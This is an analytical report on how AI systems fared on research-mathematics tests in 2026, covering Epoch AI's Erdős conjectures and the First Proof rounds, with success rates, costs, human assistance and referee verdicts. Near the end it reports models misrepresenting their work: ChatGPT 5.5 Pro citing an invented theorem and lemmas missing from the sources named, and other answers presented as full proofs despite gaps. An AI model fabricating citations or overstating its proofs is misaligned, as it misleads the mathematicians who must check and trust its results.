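| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model succeeded in all ten of its attempts at problems 74 and 126. On a first look, its six disproofs of problem 74 appear to use three different arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A success rate this high on two conjectures is unlikely to be luck, which makes the model's lead over the other models more convincing.

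On the other three problems, results varied between attempts. A user who tried problem 548 once might easily have concluded that the model couldn't solve it. The single-attempt success rate, averaged over the five problems, is 63%. The standard estimates are 100% for best-of-3 and 40% for all-3. The 63% and 100% figures are inflated because a problem needed at least one success to be included. There are also too few attempts to estimate rates precisely. With one success in three, the Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 79%, and even six successes in six are compatible with a true rate as low as 61%.

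The results varied because of both luck and differences in budget. Each of the ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while each of the four on the other problems cost more. If Epoch AI repeated the official run at $300, GPT-6 Astra would probably resolve the same two conjectures and score 3% again. With a larger budget, its score would be higher but less predictable.

Problem 548 has a short proof that was hard to find. The problem, known as the Erdős–Sós conjecture and dating from 1962, is to show that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree (a connected graph with no cycles) with k vertices, provided that n is at least k. For k = 3, the only tree is a path of two edges. A graph with more than n/2 edges must contain one, because if no two edges met, they would need more than n vertices.

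GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the same marks in two ways. In each ordering of the n vertices, every vertex joined to the first one by an edge gets a mark. If the graph has m edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! marks across all orderings. The model then proved by induction that there are at most (k − 2)n! marks if the graph does not contain the tree. Dividing 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n! by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", yet the model found it in only one of three attempts. It also found the proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the hardest of the five, in one of three attempts.

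GPT-6 Astra did not succeed on any of the remaining 63 conjectures. It made 172 completed attempts at 56 of them, between two and five for each. If it had a 10% chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded about 17 times on average. Its chance on most of these conjectures must be far lower than that in this setup, though it could still have a modest chance on a few.

The cost of a success depends heavily on which attempts are counted. The cheapest disproof of problem 74 cost $47. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate to estimate a cost of about $10,000 per resolution under the benchmark's rules. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five resolved conjectures. That total includes solving problems 74 and 126 again, so it overstates the cost of five new theorems. A mathematician planning a similar project could not estimate its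 cost from the $47 alone.

### Why a 3% score fits with high marks on coursework

Bloom chose these conjectures because specialists had tried and failed to resolve them, in many cases for decades, which is an extreme form of difficulty filtering. Lecturers, by contrast, set exercises that students who know the course should be able to solve. Most professors could solve nearly every exercise in their own courses but would expect to make no progress on one of these conjectures in three days.

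The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where the questions have known answers. But it resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, although First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered seven out of ten short research problems correctly in October.

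The requirement for a Lean proof lowers the score further. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem with an 18-page prose proof. Epoch AI notes that a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could find a correct proof of one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money while translating it into Lean. The 3% is therefore a minimum for how often GPT-6 Astra can find a correct proof at this price, and nobody knows how much higher the true rate is.

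### Results since September

By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark were no longer open, including the five that GPT-6 Astra had already resolved in Epoch AI's attempts. Many of the solutions came from the hundreds of papers that OpenAI produced with a stronger internal model and released on October 6.

Seventeen out of 68 is 25%, but this isn't comparable with the 3% because it counts solutions by anyone, human or AI, with any budget and any number of attempts. OpenAI also did not require a Lean proof for every result. Spending alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that OpenAI's average result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing power, which is not far from Epoch AI's limit. The internal model seems to have been considerably better at these problems than the version of GPT-6 Astra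 that Epoch AI tested.

The scores in the September paper don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, which all came out later. Testing newer models fairly will become harder as the new proofs enter training data. As of late October, none of the models Epoch AI had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, so the 17 solutions could not have been in their training data. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the conjectures solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. That prevents contamination but also removes the conjectures that have been easiest for AI. GPT-6 Astra would score zero on the 51 conjectures still open in late October.

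## First Proof in February 2026: attempts run and chosen by the participants

Epoch AI could count every attempt at its 68 conjectures because it ran them itself. In the first round of First Proof, the participants ran their own attempts, chose which answers to submit and gave the first estimates of how many were right. Unlike open Erdős conjectures, each problem already had a short proof that its author had not yet published.

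### The problems and the rules

The eleven mathematicians behind First Proof wanted to know whether AI systems can answer research questions without an expert's help. Most tests used contest problems, which the mathematicians considered a poor guide to research. They called the round an experiment rather than a benchmark because ten questions were too few and they had no grading scheme.

Abouzaid and colleagues first tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They kept a question only if the models could restate it from a one-page description and didn't find an earlier answer that its author had missed. None of their listed criteria required the models to fail, so they didn't filter for difficulty in the way AdvancedMathBench did. But the criteria did exclude questions that a literature search could settle, even though a working mathematician would welcome help with those.

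Problem 6, from Daniel Spielman, is one of the easier ones to state. If each vertex of a graph has a number, the energy of an edge is the square of the difference between the numbers at its ends. A set S of vertices is ε-light if, for every choice of numbers, the edges inside S have at most a fraction ε of the total energy. The problem is to determine whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph with n vertices has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

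A graph made of n/2 separate edges shows that c can't be more than 1/2. If S contained both ends of an edge, some choice of numbers would put all the energy on that edge. So for any ε below 1, however close to 1, S can contain at most one end of each edge, which limits it to n/2 vertices.

The organisers posted the questions with encrypted answers on February 5 and unlocked the answers just before midnight Pacific time on February 13. Anyone could take part with any system. The guidelines, quoted in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), barred human help with "any mathematical idea or content" or with isolating the core of a problem, but nobody enforced them. Abouzaid and colleagues write in their June report that the autonomy of the February systems was unverified and that the verdicts on correctness were an informal consensus reached on a public message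 board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

### Two problems solved by public models

The organisers ran their own tests on February 4 and 5. They gave the problems to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that discouraged web searches, and did not follow up on the replies. Only problems 9 and 10 got a correct answer.

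This score of two out of ten is closer to a best-of-4 success rate than to the one-shot score it is often called, because Abouzaid and colleagues comment on the best answer to each question across both models and both prompts. Some of the answers to problem 9 were wrong, so the single-attempt success rate was below 20%. If one of the four answers to problem 9 and all four answers to problem 10 were correct, the single-attempt rate would be 12.5%.

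Both of the solved problems were closely related to published work. Problem 9 extends a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024. Problem 10 asks for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations, and the best AI answer was faster than the method of the problem's author, Tamara Kolda. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda writes that the two models' answers were so similar that she suspected a common source, and that she found the main idea in an existing paper that neither had cited. Even when an answer is unpublished, then, some of the ideas it uses may be available to a model in published work.

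A published hint was not always enough. Martin Hairer, who set problem 1, had once posted a brief sketch of the proof on his homepage, but ChatGPT cited it as if it contained a detailed proof.

The task in problem 3 was to find a Markov chain, a process that jumps randomly between states, with a given long-run distribution, without using the formula for that distribution in the chain's rules. The models proposed the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds a chain for any distribution but violates this restriction because it uses the distribution's formula. On problem 6, ChatGPT's response stated that it had no answer and gave only the bound c ≤ 1/2. Gemini's response was presented as a full proof, but its last part was too vague to follow.

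### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight on February 14, just after the answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them had "a high chance of being correct" (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its proof of problem 2 after the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced the company that it was wrong. That left five of the six, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Several other attempts were still under review.

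OpenAI's count of five out of ten tends to overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because for some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". It didn't publish how many attempts each problem took, so a success on one of those problems is a best-of-k result with an unknown k.

OpenAI's staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. Suppose a model picks at random among four strategies, only one of which works, and always carries that one out correctly. The right suggestion would raise its success rate from 25% to 100%. The five successes therefore partly measure how well OpenAI's staff could judge an unfinished argument.

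The mathematician Michael Harris, who introduces Kolda's essay, considers these suggestions strictly against the rules. He is probably right, even though the strategies came from the model's own earlier attempts and the staff may not have added any new mathematics. Knowing which approach to pursue is a large part of solving a research problem, and the guidelines also barred help with isolating the problem's core.

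After experts commented on some of the proofs, OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify certain parts, with the stated purpose of making the reasoning easier to verify. If the model only spelled out steps it had already justified, the mathematics stayed the same. But a request to explain a particular step also reveals where an expert suspects a gap, and the longer version may contain an argument that the first draft lacked. Credit for a proof that passes after such a request therefore belongs to both the model and the expert.

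Full transcripts would show which of these happened, but OpenAI's staff had not kept clear ones, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. The company instead added example prompts meant to simulate the exchanges. It also described a way of prompting the model without human intervention, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

The staff also manually passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, so nobody else could repeat the exchange. If a harness had done this automatically, the result would have been a fair measure of the harness.

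The model was also still in training during the sprint. James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that on the first weekend it could already solve problems 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had solved. Later versions solved problem 6 and, two days after that, problem 4. The five proofs thus came from different versions of the model, and OpenAI did not report how many any single version could solve. The count may overstate what each version could do alone. It could also understate what the final version could do, since that version had little time to work on the problems that earlier ones had failed to solve.

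OpenAI acknowledged that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Outsiders can tell that the five is not a success rate because OpenAI disclosed more detail than most announcements include.

### Google DeepMind's submission

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, the agent that had earlier worked through 700 Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues pasted in the ten questions unchanged and ran two versions, A and B, built on different Gemini models. Nobody intervened while the agents worked, or afterwards asked them to explain a step. The team published the prompts and outputs, and emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the answers came out.

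In a final automated step, Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed each proof and marked it correct, fixable or wrong. It discarded version B's proof of problem 3 and rewrote version A's proofs of problems 5 and 7. This step resembles OpenAI's requests for clarification, but software made the decisions, so any improvement counts as the tested system's own work.

Aletheia abstained on problems 1, 3, 4 and 6, where both versions either reported finding no solution or ran out of time. OpenAI posted proofs for all ten problems, including some it did not believe were correct. Because Aletheia abstained, the people checking its work had fewer bad proofs to read, but OpenAI's model apparently solved two of those four problems, 4 and 6.

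Versions A and B each submitted proofs for the same six problems. Experts approved four of A's and five of B's, although they disagreed about B's proof of problem 8. So 75% of the 12 submitted proofs were correct, and picking a version at random for each of the ten problems would have given 4.5 correct proofs on average (45%). The team then chose one preferred proof per problem, which raised the reported result to six out of ten. Feng and colleagues call this a best-of-2 result and acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose.

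Both versions solved problems 2, 9 and 10, so the choice between them only mattered for problems 5, 7 and 8. On problem 7, version A's proof mistakenly applied an argument about finite shapes to an infinite space. The argument uses the Euler characteristic, which for a finite shape built from triangles is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces. If a symmetry of such a shape swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed, the vertices, edges and faces also come in pairs, so the Euler characteristic is even. This would rule out the space in problem 7, which would have an odd Euler characteristic, but the pairing argument can fail for infinite spaces. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, warned about this error in the official comments.

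Before the deadline, the team was confident that version A's proof of problem 7 was wrong and guessed that version B's was wrong too, but three experts later agreed that B's was correct. Two early verdicts on version A also changed. Its proof of problem 8 went from correct to inadequate, and its proof of problem 10 went from incorrect to correct after the team cleared up a misunderstanding with an expert. Version A's count of correct proofs therefore stayed at four, while version B's rose from two to five, partly because the team had not yet read three of its proofs.

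Problem 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space while preserving a geometric condition. Five of seven experts accepted version B's proof. The other two thought it lacked detail on how the smoothed corners are joined along the edges, which is also where the public models had gone wrong. None of the seven found an error, but they disagreed about whether the proof was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's standard for a correct answer. Counting it as a failure would lower Aletheia's result from six to five.

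Google chose the experts, some of whom were partly affiliated with the company. The grading was therefore less independent than the proof writing, though publishing the outputs let other mathematicians check them.

### How many problems did AI solve?

The table shows the results after these corrections. "No claim" means that OpenAI posted an attempt but did not list it as likely correct.

| Problem | Public models (organisers' tests) | OpenAI | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
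|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not solved | No claim | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | Not solved | Withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Not solved | No claim | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | Not solved | Likely correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Not solved | Likely correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | Not solved | Likely correct | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | Not solved | No claim | Wrong | Correct |
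| 8 | Not solved | No claim | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) |
| 9 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct |

Together, the two companies' systems solved as many as eight problems, but no single system solved that many. Choosing the better result for each problem is another form of best-of-k. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that members of the public, many using their own harnesses, added only one solved problem to the organisers' two. It also suggests that the companies may have had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed human help. OpenAI's account confirms that it used an unreleased model and human help, but how much each contributed is unknown.

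The number of problems solved in this round can therefore be given as two, three, five, six or eight. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) later described the round as success on over half the problems "with varying levels of autonomy". Early coverage was less favourable. On February 14, before experts had checked most of the proofs, Howlett wrote that outside submissions did not seem to have done much better than the organisers' two. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had solved perhaps eight problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

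The correct proofs still show that AI systems could prove research lemmas in February 2026, at least with the help that the companies disclosed. Some of these lemmas were difficult. Weinberger had listed problem 7 as open in a 2023 book, before he and two colleagues solved it, and Aletheia needed far more computing power for it than for any problem it had solved before.

The participants' attempts don't give a success rate for a model that a reader could use, because nobody counted all the attempts and reporting bias probably hid many of the failures. For someone with a ChatGPT or Gemini subscription at the time, the most relevant result was the organisers' two out of ten. That is a best-of-4 rate, and its 95% Wilson interval is still wide, at about 6% to 51%. The organisers ran all the tests themselves in the second round, which they reported in June.

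## First Proof in June and October 2026: tests run by the organisers

For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues gave ten new problems to four AI systems, allowed no human help once a system had started, and had expert referees grade all 39 proofs the systems returned. The October round tested five systems in the same way and added a penalty for wrong proofs. Unlike the February figures, each score counts every problem the system received, including the ones it failed.

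### How the June round worked

The problems again came from mathematicians' unpublished research, this time with proofs of up to eight pages. The contributors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September, and not to discuss their problems with AI systems except through a service that keeps no data. Before the test, they filed statements on what was new in each proof and how hard it had been to find.

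Entrants had to use publicly available models. As Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports, this rule kept out Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part, and it entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and no harness. The other three entries were harnesses from academic teams:

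- ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, ran mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and also used Claude and Gemini models to vet or improve its answers.
- The Moonshot harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), ran on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.
- Momus, from Princeton, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The organisers copied each team's code to a fresh cloud machine and ran it for up to 24 hours. The code could query the models and download papers, but the teams had no access to the machine.

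Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days to read the proofs, which were labelled with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each proof and graded it as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The editors then settled on one verdict for each proof, and either of the top two grades counted as a pass. An error called for only minor revisions if the referee judged that a mathematician in the field could fix it reliably enough that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct proof could not be graded lower than minor revisions because of bad writing or missing citations.

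Referees of the same proof nearly always agreed on whether it should pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the individual recommendations, and only one of the 39 proofs received both passing and failing grades. The referees were not fully independent, because they worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions. Even so, the verdicts look firmer than those of February, when experts split five to two over one of Aletheia's proofs.

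### What the four systems solved in June

| System | Passed, out of 10 | Cost of the run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil's score is probably one too low. It returned nothing for problem 6 because errors on OpenAI's servers lasted longer than the harness was set to wait. ChatGPT's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, and the referees rated it essentially flawless. Since ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on the other nine problems, Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved problem 6 too. Momus also had technical trouble, and at least four of its calls to the model showed signs of a fault.

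Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ranges instead, six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT, on the grounds that some answers were borderline. The referees' recommendations show little sign of this, because the referees did not split between pass and fail on any proof from either system. The missing answer is a better reason to doubt ProofCouncil's score.

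One of ProofCouncil's passes was for a partial answer. Problem 3 starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each weight independently enters a sum with probability p, so the sum is p on average. The task is to find every p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The value 0.4 fails because, with three weights of 1/3, the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two of them enter, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4. The same weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two weights of 1/2 rule out every p between 1/2 and 1.

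The hard part is to prove the inequality for smaller p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, could do this only for p up to 10^−46. They suspect that proving it for all p up to 1/3 would be about as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6. The referees judged this result correct and new. Like the human solution, it leaves most values of p undecided.

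The time a problem had taken its authors was a poor guide to whether a system would solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months of serious effort on the work behind problem 6, which concerns lattices built from trees, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Larry Guth needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, but no system came close to solving it. For problem 8, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang had predicted that a sufficiently advanced system would have a 40% to 50% chance of completing the last and hardest step, but none of the four systems completed it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature.

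### Seven solved problems, but not by one system

Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. The best single system solved six, and the four averaged 4.25.

Pooling is a form of best-of-k, so adding another entrant cannot lower the total. If the four systems' successes had been independent, the chance that all four failed on a problem would have been 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%, and the pooled total would have been about nine problems solved.

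Together, the four systems solved only seven problems because they mostly solved the same ones. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT solved the same five, and Momus solved only one, which the other three also solved. The seven consist of the six that ProofCouncil solved plus problem 6, for which ProofCouncil had no output because OpenAI's servers failed. ProofCouncil might have solved all seven by itself if the servers had worked.

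A mathematician would have had to pay for more than one run to get seven solutions. The four runs cost about $9,100 and produced 39 proofs, of which 22 failed. Finding the 17 good ones took 30 specialists in June. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the round's main findings.

### What the harnesses added to ChatGPT

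ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT alone, and UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much but solved no additional problems. On problem 8, the UCLA harness's proof needed major revisions and ChatGPT's was rejected, while on problem 10 the harness's proof was rejected and ChatGPT's needed major revisions.

ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT did not. Problem 3 cost $712, and problem 5, on a random partial differential equation, cost $313. All three referees of problem 5 called the proof essentially flawless, and it reached a stronger intermediate result than the human solution. But ProofCouncil also spent $1,945, or 61% of its total, on the three problems where its submitted proofs failed, including $951 on problem 4.

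The harnesses were also slower than ChatGPT. Each took about 23 hours for the whole set, except Momus, which took just under eight. ChatGPT took 5.8 hours to answer nine of the problems one after another, or about 39 minutes each.

A fairer comparison would give ChatGPT the same $3,186 budget, enough to try the whole set 27 times. The organisers ran it once, so nobody knows how many problems it would have solved at least once in 27 runs. A reader would also have had to sort through about 270 proofs. ProofCouncil did its own sorting and returned one proof per problem, which is a large part of what the extra money bought.

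### How the preliminary screen affects the scores

In April, the contributors tried their candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5 at high reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with 30 minutes per attempt. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers later used. The organisers could not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because OpenAI offered it only with data retention.

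The trial on AI models filtered the questions for difficulty, but only mildly. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* says there were about 20 candidate questions, and the trial removed only two. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search for the other found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The organisers chose among the rest to balance fields, locations and expected difficulty.

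If the two discarded problems had stayed and every system had solved them, ChatGPT would have scored 7 out of 12 (58%) instead of 50%, and ProofCouncil 8 out of 12 (67%) instead of 60%. The screen therefore probably lowered the scores by less than ten percentage points.

The screen is more of a problem for comparisons between systems. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed on all ten problems in the screen, while its three rivals used a model that nobody had screened. Together with the technical faults, this makes Momus's single success weak evidence about how good the harness is.

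### The October round

The October problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes five entrants, each with one attempt per problem. OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra without a harness, and Anthropic entered Siege, a harness built on Claude Opus 5.5. ProofCouncil returned, now running on GPT-6 Astra and several other models. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Humanize, built on Kimi K3, was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

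About 30 referees gave each proof separate scores from −1 to 1 for correctness, exposition and attribution, again without knowing which system had written it. A proof counted as correct if its correctness score was at least 0.5, and an unanswered problem scored 0.

| System | Proofs submitted | Correct | Share of the 10 problems | Share of submitted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
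| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the pooled figure was 100%, although no system had a perfect score. Solutions were counted as correct on their mathematics alone. Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four problems.

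ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's $36, and produced two more correct proofs. ProofCouncil's lead over the plain OpenAI model could be luck in either test, but it led in both June and October. The MerLean harness did worse than the model inside it, solving three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, though with ten problems that gap could also be chance.

Humanize spent about $2,000, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. The referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes from this that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. That is probably right, since even with no successes in ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate reaches only 28%. But the round tested only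 one open-weight model in one harness, and the harness may have caused some of the failures. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

### What abstention changes for a user

The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with probability p of being correct scores 2p − 1 on average, so a system should submit it only if p is above one half. In June there was no penalty for a wrong proof, and OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". ChatGPT submitted a proof for every problem, and half of the proofs failed.

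Siege was the only October system to abstain. It submitted nothing for problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, and three of its five proofs were correct. It solved fewer problems than MerLean, but its proofs were more likely to be correct. A user would have had to read an average of 1.7 Siege proofs to get one correct proof, compared with 2.5 for MerLean.

Whether MerLean or Siege is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong proof does. If a correct proof is worth 1 and a wrong one −c, where c includes the time spent finding the error, MerLean's set is worth 4 − 6c and Siege's 3 − 2c. Siege's set is worth more when c is above 1/4, which could easily be the case for research-level proofs, since checking one can take a specialist hours.

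However, abstention does not make up for a large difference in ability. GPT-6 Astra never abstained, and its set is worth 7 − 3c. This is more than Siege's set is worth unless a wrong proof does more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Of the proofs each submitted, 70% of Astra's were correct, compared with 60% of Siege's.

It is also unclear how well Siege chose when to abstain. If its five unsubmitted drafts were all wrong, it spared the reader five useless proofs without withholding any correct ones, but if they were as good as the ones it submitted, it withheld three correct proofs. Referees would have to grade the withheld drafts to settle this. Siege's 60% is also imprecise because it submitted only five proofs, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%.

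### Did the systems improve between June and October?

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous round. OpenAI's model rose from five to seven. By the verdicts in the June report, ProofCouncil rose by three, from six to nine. Its gain is two only if the missing answer to problem 6 counts as a success.

Differences of this size can arise by luck. If OpenAI's two models each had a 60% chance of solving any given problem, the second would beat the first by two or more problems about a quarter of the time. If ProofCouncil had a 75% chance on each problem in both rounds, it would solve at least three more in the second round than in the first about one time in ten.

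The test also changed. The problems were new, and their longer proofs may have made them harder. The pass mark was now a numerical score instead of a verdict of minor revisions. The outline of the October selection includes a round of refereeing but no trial on AI models. If there was no such trial, the set may have kept some problems that a literature search could solve, which would have raised the scores. Some of these changes may have raised scores and others lowered them, and nobody can say which had the larger effect.

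Giving old and new systems the same problems would answer the question more clearly. The UCLA group came closest to this in September, when it ran a new harness, Ansatz, on the June problems with GPT-5.6 Sol and no web access. Jiang and colleagues report ten passes out of ten, compared with five for the group's earlier harness. Eight of the ten came within the planned time limit of about six hours per problem. A ninth came after the team lifted the limit and forced the system to reconsider its strategy. The tenth pass was for a partial answer to problem 3.

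Language models, not referees, checked these proofs, and further sessions compared the conclusions with the published answers. In a separate run, the models that wrote the arguments also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831 intermediate results. A fresh model later rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The ten passes are therefore not comparable with the five from June.

Other evidence strengthens the case for improvement. On Epoch AI's Erdős conjectures, where all models had the same problems and rules, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and GPT-5.5 none. The cost of OpenAI's entry also fell from $117 to $36 for ten problems, or from $23 to about $5 per correct proof, and ProofCouncil's cost per correct proof fell from $531 to $210. The systems very probably got better at this kind of problem over the summer, but two sets of ten problems can't show by how much.

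### Who paid, and who took part

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund funded the June round, and Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations. The organisers had asked for donations from the companies whose systems they were considering. They used this money to create the problems and assess the proofs, including modest research funding for the referees, but not to pay the editors or directors. DARPA (the research agency of the US Department of Defense) and Google.org (Google's charitable arm) joined the funders for the October round.

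Some sponsors were therefore also contestants. Anthropic gave money in June without entering and entered Siege in October. OpenAI gave money and entered both times. Anonymous grading makes it hard for a donation to influence a verdict, and Anthropic's entry came fourth out of five. Anonymity does less to protect earlier decisions, such as the rules of entry.

Several contestants were already prominent in AI mathematics. OpenAI's June team included Mehtaab Sawhney, who had run the Erdős literature searches with GPT-5, and UCLA's included Terence Tao. ProofCouncil's team included Jasper Dekoninck of MathArena and Liam Price, who had worked on Erdős problems with Kevin Barreto. Before the June round, the ProofCouncil team asked mathematicians for practice problems, received 30 within days, and used them to tune its harness. ProofCouncil's score reflects months of expert preparation as well as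 the models it calls. An ordinary user doesn't have to repeat that preparation, because the organisers published the code.

The problems' authors suggested the referees, and one of the referees for problem 2 evidently wrote the paper that the systems had imitated. Knowing the subject that well helps a referee judge a proof, but it may also make them less patient with an answer that borrows without credit.

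## What expert referees found wrong in the proofs

The June referees failed 22 of the 39 proofs, and Abouzaid and colleagues published the verdicts and reasons. Most of the failed proofs lacked the step that made the problem hard, and had a citation, a vague paragraph or an easier theorem in its place. Very few of the reasons were algebra mistakes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, notes that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

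### Citations in place of the hard step

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed five problems in June, and each of the five proofs had a citation in place of a missing step. The clearest example is problem 4, about two four-dimensional boxes R and S. A map takes R onto S, covering it once, and doesn't increase the area of any surface. The task is to prove that if the shortest side of R is much shorter than that of S, R must still be large in at least one of two ways. ChatGPT's proof relies on a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributes to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who set the problem. The paper exists but contains no such statement. The invented theorem is essentially the result to be proved, so the rest of the proof follows easily. All three referees spotted this.

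ChatGPT's argument for problem 3, which is about sums of randomly chosen weights, relies on two lemmas. The first compares sums with arbitrary weights to sums with equal weights, and the second estimates a probability for equal weights. Together they would settle the question for every p up to 1/3, far beyond the range the problem's authors could handle. Neither lemma appears in the sources ChatGPT cited. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was open at the time.

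The error in problem 5 is much harder to see. The task is to decide whether a randomly moving curve can have more than one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution that the motion leaves unchanged. ChatGPT correctly showed that one exists. To show that there is no other, it used a fact about where the curve can go from every starting position. But the result it cited gives this fact only for "almost every" starting position, meaning all except a set that has probability zero under the known distribution.

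A simpler process shows why the difference matters. Suppose there are two rooms, and a particle moves at random within the room where it starts. Each room has its own invariant distribution. The first room's distribution gives the second room probability zero, so a statement about almost every starting point under that distribution can be true even if it fails everywhere in the second room. Such a statement therefore doesn't rule out a second invariant distribution there.

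On problem 8, ChatGPT wrote that the crucial claim follows from standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. On problem 10, it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. OpenAI may have encouraged this by asking in its prompt for "either complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements". Mathematicians also rely on citations, but the instruction lets a model that can't find a proof supply a reference instead.

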